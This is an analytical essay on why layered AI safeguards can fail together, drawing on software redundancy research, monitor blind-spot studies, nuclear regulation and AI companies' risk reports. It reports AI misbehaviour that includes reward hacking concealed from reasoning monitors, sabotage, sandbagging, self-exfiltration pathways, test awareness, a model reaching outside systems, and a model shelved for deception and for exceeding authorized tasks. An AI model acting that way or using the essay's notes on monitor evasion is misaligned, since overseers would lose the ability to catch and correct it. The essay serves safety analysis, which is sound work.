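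Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how people who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine everyone who might be hired to write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two of these programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

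P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term is the answer under independence. The second vanishes only if every input is equally likely to defeat a randomly chosen programmer, apart from inputs that never occur. Real problems have easy parts and hard parts, so the variance is almost never zero.

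Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. An average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 2% × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is fifty times as often. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the square of the average failure rate was about 0.5 in a million and the variance in failure rate across inputs was about 12.5 in a million, so nearly all joint failures came from some inputs being harder than others.

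Eckhardt and Lee stress that "independent" here describes only how the programmers are chosen. Keeping two teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes but does not make the hard inputs easier. The formula has the same form as Littlewood and Rushby's for two reactor channels, with a variance in place of the covariance because both programs come from the same pool. A variance can't be negative, so two programs from one pool can at best match independence. Two programs from different pools, such as programs that use different methods, could do better if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

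Majority voting has a further weakness. For three versions,

P(majority fails) = E[3θ² − 2θ³].

When θ is 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is also 0.5, so voting would not reduce the 1% failure rate in the example. When θ is 0.6, a vote of three versions fails 65% of the time and a vote of five fails 68%, so adding versions makes the result worse on inputs that most programmers get wrong. A monitor that can stop an action by itself avoids this problem because it does not need a majority, but it will also stop more harmless actions.

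### The same test on language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software it uses to write and run code. Their 69 attempts used five such software systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random cases on the 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests.

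Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

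Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence yet that voting among coding agents is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures each.

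Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. The published averages are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 cases. If so, a group of three fails on those cases whenever it includes at least two of the 18, as 31% of groups do. The worst groups failed 419 times, almost certainly because they included at least two of these programs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more problems. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and kept 224, leaving out short ones and those that nearly all models passed or failed. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. The researchers excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

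For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, which is F₁ × F₂ / T if one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases (such as the largest input a problem allows), where a backup would be most useful.

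Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of independence a majority vote achieves:

effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected under independence.

| Programs in the vote | All combinations | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| Five | 44% | 24% | 44% |

A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote of five did so 91% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have succeeded roughly 95% of the time. Changing the instructions made almost no difference and changing the programming language made only a small one, so a company that wants a different second opinion needs a different model. The choice of model also matters, and the two whose failures were least alike, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in votes of five.

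Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while votes that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini solved 97%. A developer choosing between one strong model and a vote that includes a weaker one should check whether the vote is any better.

Counting shared failures can also underestimate how much two programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find the causes of their mistakes. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

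The chance calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty. On Eckhardt and Lee's account, those differences are a cause of joint failure, so they are no reason to dismiss the result. A more important limitation is that the study covered contest problems and left out the largest models. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems should favour independence, because each has a clear specification and one correct behaviour, and that failures in messier software would probably be less independent. Nobody has yet tested that prediction with their method.

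### One model monitoring another

A monitor has a different job from a second program, because it has to recognize a flaw instead of producing a correct answer itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. Let b(x) be the chance that the model writing the code makes a certain kind of flaw on task x, and let t(x) be the chance that the checker misses such a flaw. If the two are independent on any given task, then

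P(flaw escapes) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

This is Littlewood and Rushby's formula again, with the first model and its checker as the two channels. Ghanem expects the covariance to be positive when both models learned from similar data, because the checker will classify patterns that the first model readily produces as normal.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted by someone else. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of flaws planted by testers and 15% of the coding agent's own. The ratio is 3, so the agent's flaws will get past the monitor three times as often as the company's tests suggest.

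The ratio is easy to measure for ordinary bugs, because coding agents make plenty of them. It is harder to measure for deliberate sabotage, since a company may have no real examples from its own agent. Results on ordinary bugs could show that a monitor shares the agent's blind spots, but not how often a misaligned agent would exploit them. Ghanem also hypothesizes, more broadly, that models from a common source fail together when they write, defend and attack software, and notes that nobody has measured this directly.

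Buying the monitor from another company solves only part of the problem. A long-established engineering standard defines independent checking as checking that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Even if they build separate models, they may train them on much of the same public code. Mathematical proofs and conventional code analysers differ more from a language model, but this helps only with the kinds of fault they cover. A human reviewer can also add an independent judgement, but it is less independent if they read the monitor's verdict first.

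Research on models as judges is another reason for caution. Ghanem cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models asked to evaluate text recognize and favour their own output. If they do so because the output looks familiar, they may also favour output from similar models. This would be especially concerning if a company used a second copy of its coding agent as the monitor. However, a preference when judging text is only indirect evidence that a monitor would overlook sabotage.

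Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Ghanem reports that in 2025 Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, after correcting for chance agreement, and found that errors were becoming more alike as capability rose. They argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger of their twelve models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared.

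The two results may be compatible, since the studies used different measures and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Their result does not support using one model to check itself, because repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in similar ways. On edge cases, the gap between same-model and cross-model similarity was especially wide for GPT-OSS, the strongest model they tested. A company choosing a monitor today would learn more from testing the particular pair of models directly than from either general trend.

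### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Two safeguards can also become linked during training, even if they had little in common at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, during one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces as it works towards an answer. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

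The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

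The model was probably taking more shortcuts and mentioning fewer of them, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have thought it had improved a great deal. A monitor that caught exactly the shortcuts the model mentioned would have missed 11.2% of all shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it missed would have roughly quadrupled.

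The accident matters for a safety case because one change affected both claims. The cleaner reasoning would have looked like evidence for the alignment claim, while the monitoring claim became weaker. A safety case that used this reasoning and the old miss rate of 11.2% would have been wrong about both. The common cause was the developer's own attempt to improve the model, which could undermine both claims even if the model wasn't plotting anything.

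Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible, and the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs. The damage was partial, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. A monitor that examined the solutions themselves would not have depended on the model's written reasoning.

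Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to any evidence a monitor relies on. If training rewards a model for looking good on that evidence, the company has to remeasure the monitor's miss rate afterwards with a check that played no part in the training.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Experiments of this kind do not exist for most alignment techniques, because nobody can yet observe how they fail in a highly capable AI system. Dung and Mai therefore approach the question by reasoning. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and ask which failure modes the main techniques share. They consider seven techniques:

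- **human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they rate highly
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles
- **weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor, human or AI, provides the training answers for a stronger model
- **debate:** two AI systems argue before a human judge, as in the safety case by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues
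- **representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own
- **iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and training then builds the combined skill into a stronger one.

The seven failure modes are general conditions that might defeat several techniques at once:

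- **cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's expense or its effect on performance
- **capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps
- **deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned
- **collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat the technique
- **emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas
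- **checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- **generalization:** a model applies what it learned from alignment training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Dung and Mai assessed all 49 combinations, using published experiments where possible and argument otherwise. For example, they judged human feedback vulnerable to extreme capability because people cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own understanding, but safe from collusion because no other AI system takes part in the rating. In the table, "yes" means that a technique is vulnerable.

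| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
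| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai find that the three cheapest techniques to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) have almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two, so by their analysis a developer who adds both to human feedback gains no protection against any of the five. They attribute the overlap to the similar way developers train models with all three techniques.

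Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering, in turn, covers most of debate's weaknesses. Dangerous generalization still threatens both, as it does every technique in the table except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from their cost, which may stop companies from using them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to afford them.

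Several of these verdicts are open to dispute. The verdict on debate and deception relies on mathematical results showing that honest strategies can win, but those results hold under idealized conditions, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Dung and Mai's text is also inconsistent with their table in places. In the text, they describe extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. In their discussion, they treat representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception, although the table and their earlier analysis also include generalization. Ranking the techniques by their number of "yes" entries would therefore give a false impression of precision.

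A shared "yes" means only that two techniques each have some chance of failing under the same condition. If each fails 10% of the time when models are deceptive, and the failures are otherwise independent, both fail in 1% of such cases; if each fails 90% of the time, both fail in 81%. The table does not distinguish between these situations or show how likely each condition is, so it can identify possible common causes of failure but cannot provide a covariance or a joint probability. Dung and Mai also chose general failure modes because techniques might share them. The table therefore omits weaknesses specific to one technique, which may make the techniques look more alike than they are.

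The picture of separate layers also fits training techniques poorly. A monitor can stop an action after alignment has failed, but human feedback and AI feedback both shape the same model's goals and tendencies, so the second technique may strengthen, weaken or undo the effect of the first. Dung and Mai partly recognize this when they ask which techniques are compatible, and they call their conclusions exploratory.

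They also left out monitoring and safety tests to limit the paper's scope, although they consider both promising as further layers because these methods work so differently. But three of the seven conditions would threaten a monitor that is a language model. A deceptive agent might hide its plans, the monitor might collude with the agent, and the agent's work might be too difficult for the monitor to check. A simple rule that denies the agent access to a system is much less vulnerable to these problems, as long as the agent cannot change or get around the rule.

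## Compensation rules in nuclear regulation and AI company policy

Regulators and companies must make decisions even when nobody can measure how often two safeguards would fail together. British nuclear inspectors face this problem with reactor software, which is usually too complex for the standard reliability calculations. Their rules let one argument or barrier make up for another within limits. AI companies' safety policies address the same question in much less detail.

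### Two legs for reactor software

In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to look for two legs, much like those in the Sizewell B safety case. The first is "production excellence", in which the operator shows that the developers followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function, and that people outside the design team did much of the checking. The second is "independent confidence-building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably by different methods, and reviews the design process and the developers' tests.

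For a coding agent, the first leg might be records of how the company trained and tested the model. The second might be outside evaluators' own tests of the finished model.

ONR accepts that strengthening one leg may reduce what inspectors require of the other, "but both legs need to be sound". This combines a compensatory rule with something like a veto threshold on each leg. ONR doesn't define "sound" numerically, so the minimum depends on the inspector's judgement and on how important the system is to safety.

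Evidence against one leg also counts against the other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR stops trusting the production process as well. The operator must then correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. By the same reasoning, if outside evaluators caught a coding agent inventing test results, the company would have to find out what in the training had produced the behaviour and where else it might appear. Training the agent not to invent results in those cases wouldn't be enough to restore confidence.

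### Repairing a specific weakness

When an operator finds gaps in the first leg, such as missing records or a skipped review, ONR expects "compensating activities". These must address the specific weaknesses found, so general strength elsewhere is not enough. The operator also has to justify its choice of activities in the safety case and show that they are effective.

The table applies this rule to invented weaknesses in a company's evidence that its coding agent is aligned.

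| Weakness | Activity that addresses it | Strength that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the safety tests leaked into the training data | Write new tests and run the evaluation again | A longer record of clean results on the old tests |
| Nobody checked the program that graded the tests | Have people regrade a large sample | Ten times as many tests with the same grader |
| One training exercise rewarded cheating by mistake | Look for cheating in many other kinds of task | Excellent records of the other exercises |

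ONR also warns against confusing compensating activities, which repair the first leg, with the second leg, which is an independent check. An operator may use the same technique for both, but the two uses must be suitably different. For example, it could analyse the code with one tool to repair the first leg and a different tool for the second. If it used the same tool for both, a weakness in that tool could undermine both legs, and the operator would be counting the same evidence twice.

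The independent team should normally examine the final product, after the manufacturer has finished its own checks and any compensating activities. A repair can introduce new faults that an examination of the earlier version would miss.

### Weak barriers and missing barriers

The two legs are arguments about a single system. ONR has a more permissive rule for separate barriers, such as two protection systems that can each shut down a reactor. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls for several independent and diverse barriers, "with vulnerabilities offset by strengths in other barriers". ONR opened the draft to public comment in July and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year (ONR, 2026).

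Two other passages in the draft apply the same idea. If designers can't demonstrate that one safety system is reliable enough, they may add a different kind of system, so that each has an easier target. ONR may also accept less certainty about the integrity of metal parts if there is effective protection against their failure. The second passage resembles the offset that interests AI companies, in which a good monitor makes weaker evidence of alignment acceptable.

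ONR limits such offsets. Its 2023 guide treats one failure per 10,000 demands as the lowest rate an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating even that rate with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. Where several diverse systems perform one of the most important safety functions and one of them is computer-based, at least one other should not be computer-based. An AI company could similarly require at least one barrier that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a fixed limit on what the agent can access.

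Another limit applies to combining modest safeguards. Many systems that run a nuclear plant day to day also reduce risk. ONR is wary of operators who multiply small risk reductions from several such computer-based systems into a large one, because it is hard to tell whether their software would fail together. If three systems each failed 30% of the time and were independent, all three would fail together only 2.7% of the time. ONR says the operator should claim a combined failure rate no lower than about 10%. If the operator wants more credit, inspectors should consider requiring it to justify each system as a full safety system, with both legs.

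A company that relies on a content filter, a monitor and a model trained to refuse harmful requests often does the same kind of multiplication. ONR's cap is crude, since the true figure could be better or worse than 10%, but it prevents a company from reaching a very low risk estimate just by adding layers it hasn't studied carefully.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stricter rule for a barrier that is missing altogether. Its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) describes five levels of defence:

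1. preventing faults
2. detecting and controlling departures from normal operation
3. controlling the accidents that the design allows for
4. limiting the consequences of severe accidents
5. responding to a release of radiation.

According to the IAEA, having several levels of defence is "not a basis for continued operation" when one is absent. Operators must keep every level available at all times and justify any relaxation for a specific mode of operation.

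Suppose each of the five levels would fail 10% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then fail together once in 100,000 times. With one level missing, the other four would fail together once in 10,000 times. An operator might still consider that low, but the IAEA doesn't accept the remaining levels as a sufficient reason to keep operating. One good reason is that the calculation assumes independence, and whatever disabled the first level may also have damaged another. The IAEA requires the levels to be independent only as far as is practicable.

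The ONR draft treats losing part of a level differently from losing all of it. Operators may take some duplicate parts of a safety system out of service, provided the safety case justifies how many, for how long and with what other precautions. When an unusual situation temporarily raises the risk, the operator can't rely only on its short duration or only on a numerical estimate of the risk.

Nuclear minimums also have exceptions. In the draft, ONR considers it unacceptable for any individual to face a risk of death from accidents above one in 10,000 a year. An existing plant that exceeds this level might continue to operate if its owner shows that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors would then seek a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible, and would otherwise consider shutting the plant down.

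Together, the nuclear rules would let a company use a strong monitor to offset weak evidence of alignment, if there were good evidence that the monitor worked. They would not let the company switch the monitor off for a month just because the model had passed its alignment tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

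If a model is below the High threshold, the deployment rule doesn't apply, so a sound inability claim can replace the safeguards the rule would otherwise require. At the Critical threshold, keeping the model inside the company does not make up for missing safeguards, because the model could cause harm before release.

It is less clear whether one safeguard can replace another once a model has reached High capability. "Sufficiently minimized" describes the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied, and sets no separate minimum for alignment or monitoring. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders. That process could allow strong monitoring to make up for doubts about alignment.

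OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misuse and misalignment separately, along with security controls. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that, for both misuse and misalignment, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Without a clear level, outsiders can't tell whether each list sets its own minimum. ONR's word "sound" is also vague, but ONR adds required activities and numerical limits, and the inspector who interprets the word doesn't work for the operator. OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision about its models, overseen by a board committee.

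In a May 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by tightening its test environments, network access and permissions, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. The pause resembles the IAEA's rule on missing levels because OpenAI held back the run while it strengthened its barriers. But the decision covered only one run and doesn't establish a general rule.

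Anthropic relies more on reports about particular risks. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, combines recommendations for the whole industry with a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports, including procedures for external review. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on version 3.0, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. The earlier Anthropic rule that Clymer and colleagues restated explicitly allowed a model's inability to replicate by itself to stand in for security and monitoring. Under a more flexible policy, which claims can replace others probably depends more on the argument in each risk report.

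Flexibility helps when the technology changes quickly, because a fixed minimum may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company can also lower a minimum it set for itself. Mowshowitz writes that the move to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on. A British nuclear operator has less freedom, because ONR judges whether its safety case is adequate.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

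In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

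OpenAI may have been enforcing a minimum for alignment. Jain referred to standards for alignment tests, not to total risk, and OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model. However, it is not publicly known whether OpenAI refused to consider its other safeguards once the model failed, or considered them and found them too weak. It is also not known whether OpenAI considered a narrower release with stricter monitoring.

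The two explanations would have led to the same decision under many conditions. Suppose one company accepts up to a 1% risk of unnoticed harm, and another requires at least 80% confidence that a model is aligned. Both would reject a model with a 30% chance of being misaligned if the monitor missed 5% of a misaligned model's harmful acts, because the risk would be 1.5% and confidence in alignment would be 70%. If the monitor missed only 1%, the risk would fall to 0.3%, and only the first company would release the model. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI would have done with much better monitoring to tell which kind of rule it followed.

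The case is still evidence that poor alignment results can stop a release in practice. It is weaker evidence of a fixed rule, because a company may treat the next model differently.

### Applying nuclear rules to systems that adapt

A misaligned AI model, unlike a reactor, might learn what its inspectors look for and wait to act until a safety system is out of service. Some nuclear rules would therefore need to be stricter for AI, and others would not work at all.

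ONR's rule about using different tools for repair and for independent checking is a good example of the first kind. If a company trains a model until it passes a test, the test no longer provides independent evidence, and the company needs another one. But a second tool might not be enough. For example, after Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, two monitors that both read the reasoning would have had the same weakness.

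Training also changes the whole model, whereas an engineer can often replace one faulty part of a reactor and leave the rest alone. A company that retrains a model to remove one weakness therefore has a strong reason to repeat its other safety tests, even those that seem unrelated. This makes ONR's preference for checking the final product more important for AI models than for reactors.

Reliability figures from large numbers of tests are much harder to transfer to AI. Engineers can study the demands that reactor software will meet in operation and test it on similar ones. The software also won't behave differently because it recognizes a test, as an AI model might.

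The rule on missing levels is also hard to apply to AI. Plant staff can check whether a pump is out of service, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it is aligned, so a company with weak evidence doesn't know whether it has a weak barrier or none. ONR's treatment of software suggests a cautious default. Without a robust justification, operators generally can't claim that a computer-based system fails less than about 30% of the time.

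An AI company could likewise assume a 30% chance that a model is misaligned until two sound lines of evidence supported a lower figure. To keep the risk of unnoticed harm below 0.1%, it would then need a monitor that missed no more than about one in 300 of a misaligned model's harmful acts. The 30% would be a convention, not an estimate, and could be too low for some models. But it would force the company to show that the monitor could provide most of the risk reduction.

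Nuclear regulators don't rely on safety rules alone when they expect an intelligent opponent. The ONR draft refers inspectors to a separate set of security principles for cyberattacks that could affect safety. AI companies could similarly apply the nuclear safety rules to ordinary mistakes, such as a faulty grading program or an incomplete test record, and use security engineering methods for weaknesses that a model might exploit deliberately.

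## How published AI risk reports combine alignment and monitoring claims

Under its current policy, Anthropic does much of its weighing of one claim against another in its risk reports, where it states how much danger it thinks its models pose. It has published several since October 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. The reports show in unusual detail how a developer combines alignment, monitoring and inability claims to reach a conclusion about risk.

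### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice, since its policy would require one only for more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk is below a limit set in advance.

The model was Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable when the work began. The danger was sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", partly on the strength of three general claims:

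- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The claims about unreliability and hiding are inability claims, and the claim about goals is an alignment claim. The claim about hiding also supports monitoring, because a model that cannot hide evidence of what it did is easier to catch.

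Anthropic ran three tests of whether Opus 4 could misbehave without being caught. In SHADE-Arena, researchers gave it an ordinary task and a harmful one to complete in secret. When Opus 4 could reason at length in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. In the second test, researchers told it to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and its sabotage was generally either obvious often enough to be caught or too weak to spoil the work. In the third, it had to misbehave rarely enough to slip past spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did very badly in the versions most like real use, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different.

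Anthropic then considered nine pathways to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general or undermine particular projects. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help future misaligned models, or damage the company by leaking its secrets. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on the company's own. It might also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

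For each pathway, Anthropic stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to misbehaviour, and features of the pathway itself, and the mix varied between pathways. Limited ability is strong reassurance against a plan that needs long, reliable and hidden work, but much weaker against a single harmful act. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, but they were also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe.

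The company did not think its general claims were sufficient by themselves. It relied on a combination of the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and "incomplete but nontrivial" monitoring and security. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these pillars could substantially increase the risk.

The alignment and monitoring claims also depend on each other. Anthropic argued that deception was very unlikely to have distorted its evidence about how much the model could hide, partly because an unreliable model would have shown signs of deception somewhere. Its evidence about the model's goals came partly from watching what the model did and wrote, and that evidence is informative only if the model cannot hide much. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information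 in its written reasoning. Google's accidental penalty had the same kind of effect. Anthropic moved away from this kind of training with its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could rely more on their reasoning.

### Why METR objected and still agreed

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, an internal review by its stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and how much training might have affected the model's written reasoning.

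METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it matters a great deal for offsets. If the tests of Opus 4's goals turned out to be worthless, the "very low" risk rating would stand only if the model's limited abilities were enough to justify it. Anthropic's remark about pillars suggests that the risk would rise, but leaves unclear whether it would rise enough to change the rating.

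METR raised a more serious objection about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had claimed only that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR thought Anthropic should specify more precisely which tasks it meant. Noticing a test, or having a misaligned goal in mind, may take only a simple thought that the model never needs to write down. Training that discourages the model from writing such thoughts down makes them more likely to stay hidden. METR therefore believed that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious.

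According to METR, this may have made Anthropic overconfident in its assessments of both the model's tendency to misbehave and the reliability of monitoring. Reasoning that the model doesn't write down would weaken both the alignment claim and the monitoring claim, so neither could make up for weakness in the other.

METR also questioned some of the evidence that Opus 4's abilities were limited. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since the company would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities. METR replied that a misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if run in a very expensive way, such as taking a vote over 1,000 attempts.

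Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It fully accepted the claim about unreliability and mostly accepted the other two. Its final list had no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. An earlier version had six significant and 17 minor issues. METR thought extensive hidden misaligned reasoning was unlikely, given both its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Even if the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks, it would probably still have fallen far short of the general ability needed to pose a sabotage risk.

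Opus 4's inability therefore offset a recognized weakness in the evidence for alignment and monitoring. This was reasonable because much of the evidence for inability came from ordinary use, where Opus 4 made arithmetic mistakes and made up software functions. A model would have to feign incompetence very widely to fake such a record. But this kind of reassurance does not last, and Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it had used.

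### Test awareness in the next reports

Anthropic saw early signs of this problem while METR and the internal team were finishing their reviews. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes showed that they were aware of being evaluated, and the company called this a warning sign in a footnote it added to the pilot. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 then addressed test awareness separately in its argument about Claude Opus 4.6.

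The first claim in that argument rests on prior expectations. Earlier models had not shown dangerous goals, Anthropic saw little in the training that would encourage them, and researchers had found it difficult to produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model even on purpose. The second claim rests on the alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews before deployment, which found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third claim is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment. To support it, Anthropic cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and discusses how aware the model was of being tested and how realistic the tests were.

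In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the claim that the model cannot undermine the assessment is a side-claim, without which the good results would not justify the conclusion about alignment. But the model's limited reliability only partly supports this claim. To pass a test dishonestly, a model may need only to recognize the test and behave well until it ends, which is much easier than carrying out a long secret project. METR had made a similar point about simple reasoning in the pilot.

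When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, it could draw on evidence that Anthropic had not produced, including preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations and METR's own estimate of the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. It helps to check the claim about reliability but not the one about test awareness. Unreleased evaluations are more helpful for checking test awareness because a developer cannot have trained its model on them, although a model might still recognize an unfamiliar test as a test.

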